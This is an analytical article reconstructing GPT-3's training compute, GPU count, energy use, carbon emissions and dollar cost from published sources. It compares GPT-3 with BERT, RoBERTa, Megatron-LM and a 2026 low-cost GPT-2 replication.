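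Microsoft has been more direct. Its later post on A100 servers described the machine built for OpenAI and continued, "Using this supercomputer, OpenAI unveiled in May their 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model". By "unveiled", Microsoft almost certainly meant "trained". In 2024, Russinovich and Scott both said explicitly that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its first Azure supercomputer. GeekWire reported the same in its account of the trial.

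Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which benefits from the association with a famous model but also owned the machine and would know what ran on it. OpenAI came close to confirming the link in its 2021 post, which lists GPT-3 first among the large models its clusters were built to support. The post's writers, Eric Sigler and Benjamin Chess, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. They do not name the 2020 machine, but they mention Azure's systems for managing groups of servers. This evidence and the paper's reference to a Microsoft cluster leave little doubt that GPT-3 ran on the supercomputer.

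### How many of the 10,000 GPUs GPT-3 used

Microsoft disclosed that the cluster had 10,000 GPUs. Neither company appears to have disclosed how many of them trained GPT-3, though many accounts assume it was all 10,000. The often-quoted training time of 14.8 days comes from a calculation that makes the same assumption.

The GPT-3 paper says the model was trained on "part of" the cluster, which suggests that the run did not use all of its GPUs. The phrase could be loose, or it could refer to a machine that Microsoft was still expanding.

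Memory sets a minimum number of GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's parameters, gradients and optimizer state take up 2.8 TB, which would fill 88 V100s with 32 GB of memory each, before counting activations. A cluster of that size would have taken more than three years to train the model at the speed Nvidia assumed.

The dates give a more useful minimum for the number of GPUs. If OpenAI had to wait until the machine was complete in late January 2020, it had about four months before the paper came out. Training GPT-3 in that time would have taken around 850 V100s at Nvidia's assumed speed, and more if the GPUs ran slower or OpenAI left time to evaluate the model. The number could be lower if OpenAI had used part of the unfinished machine in 2019. It could not have started much earlier than that, because GPT-3's training data includes web pages collected in 2019.

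| V100s used for GPT-3 | Share of the cluster | Training time at Nvidia's assumed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.5 months |
| 2,500 | 25% | 6 weeks |
| 5,000 | 50% | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 100% | 11 days |

Every row except the first fits between January and May. The table also leaves out any slowdown in each GPU as more are added, which makes it optimistic for the larger GPU counts.

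OpenAI's 2021 post shows why a single run would not normally occupy a whole cluster. Research teams shared each cluster, and OpenAI gave every team an allocation because people had begun to have trouble getting their intended share of capacity. Teams could borrow one another's idle servers for low-priority work. A single server failure would also stop one of OpenAI's biggest jobs, which then had to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. A job on ten times as many servers would stop about ten times as often, if each server were equally reliable.

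OpenAI tested every server when it started up and again at intervals, to catch bad GPUs before they could interrupt a run. Each test needed exclusive use of the GPU for seconds or minutes, so some of the cluster was always unavailable for training. None of this rules out that OpenAI gave GPT-3 the full machine for a while. The post discusses an experiment that might request all of a cluster's capacity, but only as an example of a scheduling problem.

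The "7,500 nodes" in the post's title are servers, not GPUs. If every node had eight GPUs, the total would be 60,000, but some had none, and OpenAI does not give the proportion. The post also appeared eight months after Microsoft's announcement and describes several clusters that could not communicate with one another. It therefore can't be used to check the figure of 10,000 GPUs, or to work out how much of the machine GPT-3's training used.

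It does describe the network, for which Microsoft had given only one number. OpenAI's clusters had full bisection bandwidth, meaning that one half of the servers could send data to the other half at full speed. The software could then place a job on any free servers, regardless of which were close together. This helps with a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI split both within layers and across them.

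### A 2026 cluster for comparison

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had the computing power of about 510,000 H100s in May 2026. The H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix operations, roughly eight times that of a V100. The 2020 machine's 10,000 V100s therefore equaled fewer than 1,300 H100s, and Abilene had about 400 times as much computing power.

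Oracle owns the Abilene site, which was not the largest in the world even then. Epoch AI credited Meta's Prometheus with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s that month and projected that Abilene would reach about a million by November 2026. Epoch AI's figures cover whole sites, so, like Microsoft's 2020 announcement, they don't show how much of the hardware any one model used.

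## The GPT-3 training run: operations, throughput, GPU-years and energy

Outsiders can estimate the total GPU time and energy of GPT-3's training run from the amount of arithmetic, the speed of each GPU and the power each GPU drew, even though they don't know how many GPUs OpenAI used. OpenAI published the amount of arithmetic in the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. It gave the speed and power figures privately to Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, who published them in April 2021.

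### What OpenAI published

Brown and colleagues describe a network with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 96 attention heads in each layer. These numbers almost completely determine the parameter count, because a layer of this design has about 12 × width² parameters. For GPT-3 that makes

12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion.

Narayanan and colleagues' version of the formula also includes the embedding tables and a few small terms, which bring the total to 174.6 billion parameters. OpenAI rounded this to 175 billion.

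The model processed 300 billion tokens in passages of 2,048. OpenAI started with batches of 32,000 tokens and raised them to 3.2 million early in the run, so training took roughly 100,000 steps.

The data set was much larger than 300 billion tokens. OpenAI sampled more often from the text it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

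| Source of text | Tokens available | Passes during training | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 0.44 | 180 billion |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 19 billion | 2.9 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 | 23 billion |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 | 24 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 | 10 billion |
| Total | 499 billion | | 292 billion |

Rounding in the published figures can explain the gap between 292 and 300 billion. Using all 499 billion tokens in the data set as D would overestimate the training compute by two-thirds.

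OpenAI combined tensor and pipeline parallelism to train GPT-3. It chose the model's exact dimensions partly so that the work would divide evenly among the GPUs, but "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not give the number of GPUs per copy of the model.

The paper's list of contributions credits Prafulla Dhariwal with developing memory optimizations for "fully half-precision training". If OpenAI stored the parameters, gradients and both of Adam's averages as 16-bit numbers, it needed 8 bytes per parameter instead of the usual 16. A copy of GPT-3 would then have needed at least 44 V100s instead of 88, not counting activations.

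### Counting the operations

The operation count is

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3.00 × 10^11) = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI published the same total, so its figure is evidently a plain 6ND count that leaves out attention. The formula also works for the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained for the paper. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the compute for all eight, and 6ND reproduces every entry to within 2 percent.

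Including attention would add at most 2.8 percent, or 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That upper limit is more than Nvidia used to train the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM model. The actual figure is lower because GPT-3 alternates between layers in which tokens attend to all earlier tokens and layers in which they attend mainly to nearby ones.

GPT-3 took about 40 times as much compute as that model and 20 times as much as Turing-NLG. The usual total excludes the seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which add 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14 percent. It also excludes any failed or experimental runs, and OpenAI has not published how many there were.

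The GPT-3 paper compares the "several thousand petaflop/s-days" used to train GPT-3 with "tens of petaflop/s-days" for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. The GPT-2 figure is consistent with the account that OpenAI trained the model for a week on 32 TPU devices, which would have performed 22 to 44 petaflop/s-days at ordinary utilization. In the same time, 32 single chips would have performed at most 11 petaflop/s-days, and 256 devices at least 176. But the figure is too vague to confirm that account, since 256 chips would also have performed tens of petaflop/s-days.

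### The speed OpenAI measured

On February 4, 2021, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 training GPT-3 ran at 24.6 TFLOP/s and drew 330 watts. He also gave them the data center's overhead factor for cooling and power delivery, 1.10. Their paper also thanks Christopher Berner of OpenAI, who had helped optimize the company's clusters for its largest models. The figures therefore come from people in a position to know them, but OpenAI has not published the measurements or explained how it made them.

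Against the V100's peak of 125 TFLOP/s, the utilization was

24.6 / 125 = 19.7 percent.

The speed also confirms that OpenAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic, because the V100 can't exceed 15.7 TFLOP/s in 32-bit.

Google's large models of the time ran at 28 to 39 percent of peak speed on TPU v3 chips, according to Patterson and colleagues. In these training runs, the TPUs did twice as much arithmetic per watt as the V100s, even though the V100 has a slightly higher peak speed and a lower power limit, and so on paper does 1.5 times as much per watt as the TPU.

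GPT-3's size does not explain the low utilization, since larger matrices usually keep a GPU busier. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of the same size at 140 TFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 A100s, or 45 percent of peak. That figure counts the work of recomputing activations; without it, utilization was about 34 percent. The tests were short but included data loading and communication between servers. Fused kernels alone had made training 19 percent faster. Nvidia also had newer chips, a faster network and another year to improve its software, and OpenAI has not published enough to show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

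OpenAI's 24.6 TFLOP/s may also include the recomputation of activations. Patterson and colleagues calculate the training time by dividing the 6ND total by this speed, which is correct only if the speed excludes recomputation. If OpenAI recomputed all the activations and counted that work, model utilization was about 15 percent and the run took a third longer than Patterson and colleagues calculated.

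Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* lists model utilization for several large models and offers some indirect evidence. Google multiplied Nvidia's published speeds by 0.75 to remove the repeated arithmetic, but its 21 percent utilization for GPT-3 is too high to have come from reducing Sutskever's figure in the same way. Google therefore seems to have assumed, like Patterson, that Sutskever's figure did not include recomputation. That doesn't confirm how OpenAI measured it.

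Google's figure of 21 percent is slightly higher than 19.7 percent. Google cites the 2022 paper on PaLM for this figure. PaLM is a 540-billion-parameter language model that reached 46 percent utilization on TPU v4 chips. Part of the gap arises because PaLM's measure, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* also uses, counts attention. This raises GPT-3's utilization from 19.7 to 20.2 percent. The rest of the gap must come from a different speed or peak. Dividing 24.6 TFLOP/s by the 112 TFLOP/s peak of the V100's PCIe version gives 22 percent, so assuming that chip doesn't reproduce Google's figure either. Google's table omits the speed it used for GPT-3 and leaves the number of V100s blank.

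### Where "10,000 V100s for 14.8 days" comes from

The table of training runs in Patterson and colleagues' paper lists GPT-3 with 10,000 chips and a training time of 14.8 days. The same rows give exact figures for Google's models, which the paper's mostly Google-based team could look up, and don't mark GPT-3's numbers as different.

The explanation is in the paper's first appendix. Its source for the chip count is an Nvidia press release about GPT-3 that "suggests" OpenAI used 10,000 V100s. This is apparently Nvidia's early post on GPT-3, in which 10,000 was the size of Microsoft's whole supercomputer. Patterson and colleagues then calculated the training time from that number:

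(3.14 × 10^23) / (10,000 × 24.6 × 10^12) = 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 would produce the same emissions, and that they needed one number for the table. A footnote lists speed, power, total operations and the data center's overhead as what OpenAI had measured, but not the number of GPUs or the training time.

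Others then repeated the numbers without the explanation. In a passage about the limits of data parallelism, Narayanan and colleagues also state that training GPT-3 took roughly 10,000 GPUs. Most of them worked at Nvidia and might have had inside knowledge, but they give no source and could have taken the figure from Nvidia's post.

The 14.8 days can't be used to check the operation count, because the training time was calculated from that count. Multiplying 10,000 GPUs by 14.8 days and 24.6 TFLOP/s therefore returns the original 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and doesn't show that the two methods of estimating compute agree.

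The evidence supports a total of about 148,000 GPU-days, the operation count divided by the number of operations one V100 performed per day at the measured speed. Any combination of GPUs and days that multiplies to that total fits equally well, such as 10,000 GPUs for 15 days, 5,000 for a month or 1,000 for 148 days. If OpenAI had only the four months between the supercomputer's completion and the paper, it needed at least 1,200 GPUs.

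Even 148,000 GPU-days may be too low. If the measured speed includes recomputation, the total could be as high as 197,000. The speed may also have been measured only while training ran smoothly. If OpenAI lost as much to restarts as *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, the total would be about 172,000 GPU-days.

### Estimates from 77 to 405 GPU-years

At 24.6 TFLOP/s per GPU, training GPT-3 took 405 GPU-years. Before OpenAI shared that speed, others had to assume one, and their estimates ranged from 77 to 355 GPU-years.

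The best-known early estimate is from Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU cloud company Lambda. Li divided the published 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by 28 TFLOP/s and got 355 GPU-years. According to a footnote, Li did not measure the 28 TFLOP/s but doubled the V100's theoretical 32-bit peak of 14 TFLOP/s. Li knew that the Tensor Cores had a peak of 112 TFLOP/s but expected language models to run at most four times faster than with 32-bit arithmetic. The assumed 28 TFLOP/s was 14 percent higher than the speed OpenAI measured.

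*Carbontracker* (Anthony, Kanding and Selvan, 2020), which describes a tool for tracking the energy use of machine learning, assumes a much higher speed. It supposes that OpenAI used the fastest version of the V100, the V100S, and divides the operation count by that GPU's peak of 130 TFLOP/s. The result is 27,956 GPU-days, or 77 GPU-years, equivalent to about 310 GPUs running for 90 days. Because it assumes peak speed, this is a lower limit and not a realistic estimate.

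Narayanan and colleagues give Nvidia's estimate that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100, and NVIDIA's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* gives the equivalent 36 years on eight. Neither states the speed it assumes. Dividing the 6ND total by 288 years gives 34.6 TFLOP/s. But Nvidia's formula for training time counts 8 operations per parameter per token, to include recomputation, which gives about 46 TFLOP/s.

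Nvidia probably meant the higher number. With its improved software, it had trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs at about 50 TFLOP/s per V100, also counting recomputation. The 288 years therefore seem to describe how much V100 time GPT-3 would have needed with Nvidia's software, and OpenAI's run was slower.

| Estimate | Speed per V100 (TFLOP/s) | Basis for the speed | GPU-days | GPU-years |
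|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues | 24.6 | OpenAI's measurement | 148,000 | 405 |
| Li | 28 | Twice the 32-bit peak | 130,000 | 355 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 34.6 (implied, by 6ND) | Not stated | 105,000 | 288 |
| Anthony and colleagues | 130 | Full 16-bit peak of a V100S | 28,000 | 77 |

These estimates differ only in the GPU speed they use, since they all describe the same model and the same 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI's default of 30 percent utilization would give 266 GPU-years, about a third below the figure based on OpenAI's measurement.

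The best single figure is 405 GPU-years, because it alone uses a speed from the actual run. Training times based on Nvidia's 288 GPU-years are all too short by the same proportion. For example, 10,000 GPUs would need 11 days at Nvidia's implied speed and 15 days at the measured speed.

### Rebuilding the 1,287 megawatt-hours

Brown and colleagues did not publish the energy used in training. They wrote only that it was considerable, and that the finished model could generate 100 pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The usual figure for training, 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh), is from Patterson and colleagues, who calculated it as

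energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy a data center uses in total divided by the energy that reaches its computers. OpenAI's 1.10 means that cooling and power delivery added 10 percent. At the measured speed the run took 3.55 million GPU-hours, so the energy was

(3.55 × 10^6) × 0.330 kW × 1.10 = 1.29 million kWh,

or 1,287 MWh before rounding the GPU-hours. By the paper's estimate for generating text, the same energy would produce about 320 million pages.

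The number of GPUs cancels out of this calculation. Ten thousand GPUs would have drawn about 3.6 megawatts for two weeks, and 1,000 would have used the same energy by drawing a tenth of that power for ten times as long. The 1,287 MWh figure is therefore much better supported than the 14.8 days in the same table.

It still depends on what the 330 watts covered. In their table, Patterson and colleagues describe the figure as the average power of the whole system per GPU, including memory, fans, network adapters and the server's main processors. In their appendix, they describe it as the power OpenAI measured for the V100s. The table is probably right, because the usual server version of the V100 is limited to 300 watts and could not average 330. But Microsoft did not publish which version it installed, and Nvidia ran the V100s in its DGX-2 servers at up to 350 watts.

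If the 330 watts covered only the GPUs, the total would be higher. Anthony and colleagues cite tests of Lenovo servers in which GPUs used about 70 percent of the power. At that ratio, GPT-3 would have used about 1,800 MWh. If the speed instead included recomputation, the run would have taken longer and used about 1,700 MWh.

Anthony and colleagues estimated the training energy at 189 MWh, about a seventh of the later figure. Most of the difference arises because they assumed the GPUs ran at peak speed, which makes the run 5.3 times shorter. They also used the V100S's power limit of 250 watts and added nothing for the rest of the server, though the GPU used only 50 to 60 percent of the energy in their own experiments. Their PUE of 1.125, an average for new Microsoft data centers in 2015, was close to the actual value.

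GPT-3 used about twice as much energy per operation as the four large Google models in Patterson and colleagues' table. One of them, the chatbot Meena, used a little over a third of GPT-3's compute but less than a fifth of its energy. The comparison isn't exact, because the totals for Google's models come from measured speeds and may include repeated arithmetic, while GPT-3's total is a 6ND count.

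### Why the 552 tonnes are less certain

To get from energy to emissions, Patterson and colleagues multiplied 1,287 MWh by the average carbon intensity of the US electricity grid in 2020, which was 0.429 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kWh:

1,287,000 kWh × 0.429 kg/kWh = 552,000 kg,

or 552 tonnes. CO2 equivalent includes other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. For scale, the paper puts a round trip by a full-size passenger jet between San Francisco and New York at 180 tonnes for the whole plane.

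They used the national average because they had no grid data for the Microsoft data center where OpenAI trained the model. The average is a reasonable placeholder, but few data centers are on a grid that matches it. The carbon intensity of the grids that powered Google's runs in the same paper ranged from 0.201 kg per kWh in North Carolina to 0.545 in Taiwan. Using the same 1,287 MWh, training GPT-3 would have emitted about 260 tonnes on the North Carolina grid and 700 on the Taiwan grid.

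Purchases of clean energy can widen the range further. Patterson and colleagues give both gross emissions, based on the local grid, and net emissions, which subtract carbon-free electricity that a company buys on the same grid in the same hour. Subtracting it lowers the carbon intensity of Google's Iowa data center from 0.478 to 0.080 kg per kWh. At the lower rate, training GPT-3 would have emitted about 100 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues had no such information for Microsoft, so they list 552 tonnes for both gross and net emissions.

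Anthony and colleagues also used a US average, the slightly higher 2017 figure, and estimated "up to" 85 tonnes. Because they assumed peak speed, this is closer to a minimum for that grid. Nearly all of the gap between 85 and 552 tonnes comes from the difference in energy.

Both estimates cover only the electricity for the final training run. They exclude the manufacture of the GPUs and the energy used to run the model since. Patterson and colleagues point out that most companies use more energy running their models than training them.

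### The bug OpenAI left in

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that included some of the answers to the benchmarks used to test it. Brown and colleagues had tried to prevent this by searching the training data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. Their software deleted each match and the text around it, and discarded documents that this split into more than ten pieces. But a bug made the filter miss overlaps in long documents such as books. The team found the problem when it checked for remaining overlaps, and decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

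Instead, Brown and colleagues estimated how much the overlap had inflated the scores. For each benchmark, they removed every question that shared text with the training data and scored the model on the rest. Most results barely changed. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 79.3 percent. Several other benchmarks were almost entirely in the training data, so the team left them out of the paper.

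Retraining would have taken another 148,000 GPU-days, or perhaps more. On 1,000 GPUs, that is nearly five months, which makes the decision not to retrain easy to understand. Even if OpenAI did have all 10,000 GPUs to itself, two more weeks on the entire supercomputer would have been a long time for cleaner test scores.

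## What the training runs cost

OpenAI decided that retraining GPT-3 would cost too much, but it has never published what the first run cost. Outsiders' estimates range from $2 million to $49 million, partly because they count different things.

The narrowest estimates count the value the GPUs lost during the final training run, plus the electricity. Others value the same run at cloud rental rates, which also have to cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit. A broader total adds the compute for experiments, smaller models and failed runs, and the broadest adds the salaries of the model's developers.

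### Renting the GPUs for GPT-3

The best-known figure, $4.6 million, is a rental price. Li multiplied 355 GPU-years by the $1.50 an hour that Lambda charged for a V100:

355 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $4.66 million.

Li priced the run for a customer looking for the cheapest cloud, but OpenAI used Microsoft's. At the speed OpenAI measured, the run took 405 GPU-years, which would cost $5.3 million at the same GPU price. If that speed includes the work of recomputing activations, the cost rises to as much as $7.1 million.

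Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* estimates that training GPT-3 cost $4,324,883 in inflation-adjusted dollars. The estimate is much less precise than its seven digits suggest. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying GPU-hours by a historical rental price, a method described in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). For each model they chose the cloud its developer most likely used, which for OpenAI was Azure, and by default they took the listed price for a three-year commitment. Few training runs last that long, but the researchers judged this rate the closest match to what customers actually pay, because quotes from cloud companies showed that customers could negotiate prices well below the public ones. Over GPT-3's 3.55 million GPU-hours, the estimate comes to $1.22 per GPU-hour.

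In 2022, Ben Cottier, who co-led that research, had made a much higher estimate of $12 million for the final run, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $33 million. His general formula started from the on-demand price, which customers pay without a commitment, and took off 37 percent for a one-year commitment or 70 percent if the developer owned the hardware. At OpenAI's measured speed, $12 million works out at about $3.40 per GPU-hour, so the estimate probably includes little or no discount. The interval corresponds to prices between $1.40 and $9.30 per GPU-hour, so Lambda's $1.50 falls just inside it.

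These estimates assume similar amounts of GPU time, so they differ mainly in the hourly price. Nobody outside the two companies knows what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its investor and exclusive cloud provider. Cottier and colleagues warn that public rental prices are less reliable when a developer has such a special partnership. Rental prices are still useful when little else is known. Epoch AI calculated the cost of training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, from estimates of the cluster's size, the training time and the price per GPU-hour, because it had better evidence for those than for the number of operations.

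### Owning the hardware

Because cloud companies need to make a profit, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses rental prices only as an upper bound. Its method spreads the purchase price of each GPU over two years of use. By this method, GPT-3's 405 GPU-years would cost $2.3 million at a 2018 price of $11,458 per V100. But the study assumed 35 percent utilization for every model, and at that rate GPT-3 would have needed only 228 GPU-years, or $1.3 million. The method leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the electricity.

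Cottier and colleagues include all three and replace the fixed lifetime with gradual depreciation. They start from the price of one GPU and add its share of the server and the network. For a V100 that makes

$11,458 × 1.69 × 1.23 = $23,800.

The 1.69 is the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server divided by the price of eight separate V100s, and the 1.23 covers the network between servers. The estimate also assumes that hardware loses value at a continuous rate of 32 percent a year because newer chips offer more speed for the same money. After the first year, 72 percent of the original value remains.

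If OpenAI started training GPT-3 about 1.7 years after it could have bought V100s, each GPU and its share of the equipment would have been worth about $13,700 and losing about 50 cents of value per hour. Over 3.55 million GPU-hours, the lost value comes to $1.8 million. Electricity would add only about $90,000, assuming 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and the 1,287 MWh that Patterson and colleagues calculated. The total agrees with the $2 million in Epoch AI's table of training costs, which uses 2023 dollars.

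Cottier and colleagues expect the true depreciation and energy cost of a GPU-trained model to be between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. For GPT-3, that means $600,000 to $8 million. The number of GPU-hours is usually the least certain input, but it is better known for GPT-3 than for most models because OpenAI measured the training speed.

Cottier and colleagues also checked both methods against two models of about GPT-3's size whose developers reported costs. Meta's OPT-175B, a 2022 replication of GPT-3, trained on A100s for 793.5 hours. Its developers recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. Both methods gave lower figures, $1.5 million for rental and $700,000 for depreciation plus energy. For BLOOM, an openly released model from the same year, Cottier and colleagues calculated a cost of $1.2 million from the project's grant and the final run's share of its energy.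 That falls between their depreciation estimate of $800,000 and their rental estimate of $2 million.

Depreciation also doesn't show how much a buyer must spend up front. At $23,800 per GPU, the 10,000 V100s in the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI would have cost about $240 million, more than 100 times the value they lost while training GPT-3. Microsoft has not published what it paid, and it probably received a discount for such a large order.

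### Experiments and salaries

To account for experiments and failed runs, Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. There is little evidence for this factor. Counting OpenAI's seven smaller versions of GPT-3 gives only a minimum, 1.14. OPT-175B's developers estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63 percent of the compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. Cottier and colleagues estimate hardware costs of $4 million over GPT-3's entire development.

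Cottier's 2022 estimate for all of GPT-3's compute was $49 million, with an interval from $15 million to $130 million. It assumed that the total was three times the cost of the final run, with a range of two to five, based on intuition and one expert's opinion. Tripling the $12 million estimate for the final run gives only $36 million. The higher figure is consistent with the average of a simulation that combines the ranges for the run's cost and the multiplier, because a few very expensive outcomes pull the average above the midpoint. The 2022 total is about 12 times the later estimate. A factor of six comes from the cost of the final run, and a factor of two from the larger allowance for experiments.

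To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3 and assumed that the typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model. They put the median cost of employing a contributor at $330,000 a year, including company shares. For each of the four models they studied in this detail, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost and research staff 29 to 49 percent. If GPT-3's $4 million in hardware falls within that range, the whole project cost $6 million to $9 million. The staff cost is especially uncertain because OpenAI's shares were hard to value at the time. The total also leaves out data center staff and the cost of acquiring the training text.

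| What the estimate covers | GPT-3 | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, depreciation and electricity | $2 million | Epoch AI |
| Final run, cloud rental | $4.3 million | Stanford HAI |
| Final run, cloud rental | $4.6 million | Li |
| Final run, cloud rental | $5.3 million | Lambda's price at OpenAI's measured speed |
| Final run, cloud rental | $12 million | Cottier's 2022 estimate |
| Hardware for all training and experiments | $4 million | Cottier and colleagues |
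| All compute | $49 million | Cottier's 2022 estimate |
| Whole project, with salaries | $6–9 million | Implied by Cottier and colleagues |

The best-supported estimate for renting the machines for the final run is $5.3 million, because it combines a measured speed with a price that a company charged. The $2 million figure is closer to the run's cost to the owner of the machines.

### Early estimates for BERT

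In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated the cost of training BERT from Nvidia's report that it had trained the model on 64 V100s in 79.2 hours. The run would cost $3,751 at $0.74 per GPU-hour, the rate for cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment, or $12,571 at the on-demand rate of $2.48.

Stanford HAI estimates that Google's original run of BERT-Large cost $3,288, compared with $6,912 at list price. The estimate works out to $2.14 per device-hour, less than half the list rate, which is consistent with a long-term discount.

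*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), a review from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, gives prices for training BERT models of several sizes on 15 GB of text.

| Parameters | One run | With tuning and repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

The higher prices are 20 times the cost of one run because they assume that a developer tries two configurations and trains each ten times. All the prices come from AI21's internal data and assume cloud machines at list price. The review does not name the hardware, its speed or the hourly rate, so nobody can check the $10,000 for a model of BERT-Large's size. List prices can also be far higher than ownership costs. The review estimates that one run of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, cost well above $1.3 million at list price. Epoch AI puts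 the depreciation and energy for T5 at $80,000, using an estimate of what it cost Google to produce its own TPUs.

### Every V100 run at $1.50 an hour

The table below prices the V100 runs of 2019 and 2020 at Lambda's $1.50 per GPU-hour, or $36 per GPU-day, to make them easier to compare. The prices don't estimate what anyone paid, because Nvidia owned its cluster and no one could rent 1,472 V100s by the minute at this rate. The last column divides the price by the operation count, which leaves out recomputed activations.

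| Run | GPU-days | Price at $1.50 per GPU-hour | Price per 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 16 GPUs | 45 | $1,600 | $930 (if the recipe was the same) |
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 256 GPUs | 42 | $1,500 | $870 |
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 1,024 GPUs | 48 | $1,700 | $990 |
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 53 minutes | 54 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| BERT-Large, Nvidia, 47 minutes | 48 | $1,700 | $990 |
| BERT-Large, DeepSpeed, 16 GPUs | 22 | $800 | $630 |
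| BERT-Large, DeepSpeed, 44 minutes | 31 | $1,100 | $890 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 1,024 | $37,000 | $4,100 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps (at the same pace) | 5,100 | $184,000 | $4,100 |
| Megatron-LM, 355 million parameters | 241 | $8,700 | $2,600 |
| Megatron-LM, 2.5 billion | 1,270 | $46,000 | $1,900 |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion | 4,710 | $170,000 | $2,200 |
| Megatron BERT, 3.9 billion | 12,800 | $460,000 | $1,900 |
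| Turing-NLG, 17 billion (estimated time) | 4,500–6,100 | $160,000–220,000 | $1,000–1,400 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 148,000 | $5.3 million | $1,700 |

A V100 running at full speed would do 10^20 FLOP for about $330, so anything above that in the last column is the cost of low utilization. RoBERTa's training cost more than six times as much per operation as DeepSpeed's run on one server. GPT-3's price per operation was unremarkable, and the run was expensive because of its size.

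Stanford HAI estimates that RoBERTa cost $160,018 to train. If the run took one day on 1,024 V100s, that would be $6.50 per GPU-hour, over five times the rate implied for GPT-3. If it took five days, the rate would be $1.30. Epoch AI's researchers therefore seem to have priced about five days of training, which is how long 500,000 steps would have taken at the pace of the one-day run.

Epoch AI's depreciation figures are lower than the prices in the table, as expected. Epoch AI lists $90,000 for RoBERTa, $100,000 for the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM and $200,000 for Megatron's BERT. But it lists only $50,000 for Turing-NLG, half the figure for Megatron-LM, even though Turing-NLG required about twice the arithmetic. Turing-NLG used its GPUs more efficiently, and V100s had lost some value by the time Microsoft trained it, but those differences probably do not explain the whole gap. Epoch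 AI's individual figures are too rough to rank models whose costs are this close.

### GPT-2 for $73

The usual cost figure for GPT-2, $43,000, is the list price of a week on 32 TPU devices. Strubell and colleagues also gave a lower price of $12,902, for devices that Google could take back at any time. Epoch AI puts depreciation and energy at $4,000, but it uses the estimated cost of producing a TPU, so its figure is a poor guide to what a company that didn't make the chips would pay.

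In January 2026, Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* reported that a model costing about $73 to train had outscored GPT-2. The run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s, which rents for about $24 an hour. On CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests, the new model scored 0.2585 and GPT-2 scored 0.2565.

The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by 60 percent a year. Both prices are for renting the machines for a single run. Epoch AI's $4,000 figure measures depreciation, so dividing it by the $73 rental price, which gives a 55-fold drop, would compare two different kinds of cost.

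Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. A rough division is possible because the documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's open-source training code, gives the run's total compute as 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s, each at its peak of 990 TFLOP/s, could have done twice that in the run's 3.04 hours, so utilization was about 50 percent. GPT-2's utilization is unknown, so the table below shows the division for two assumed values. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 matches the lower value.

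| Source of the saving | If GPT-2 ran at 20% utilization | If GPT-2 ran at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper rent for the same peak speed | 5.4 times | 5.4 times |
| Higher utilization | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Fewer operations | 44 times | 88 times |
| All three multiplied | about 590 times | about 590 times |

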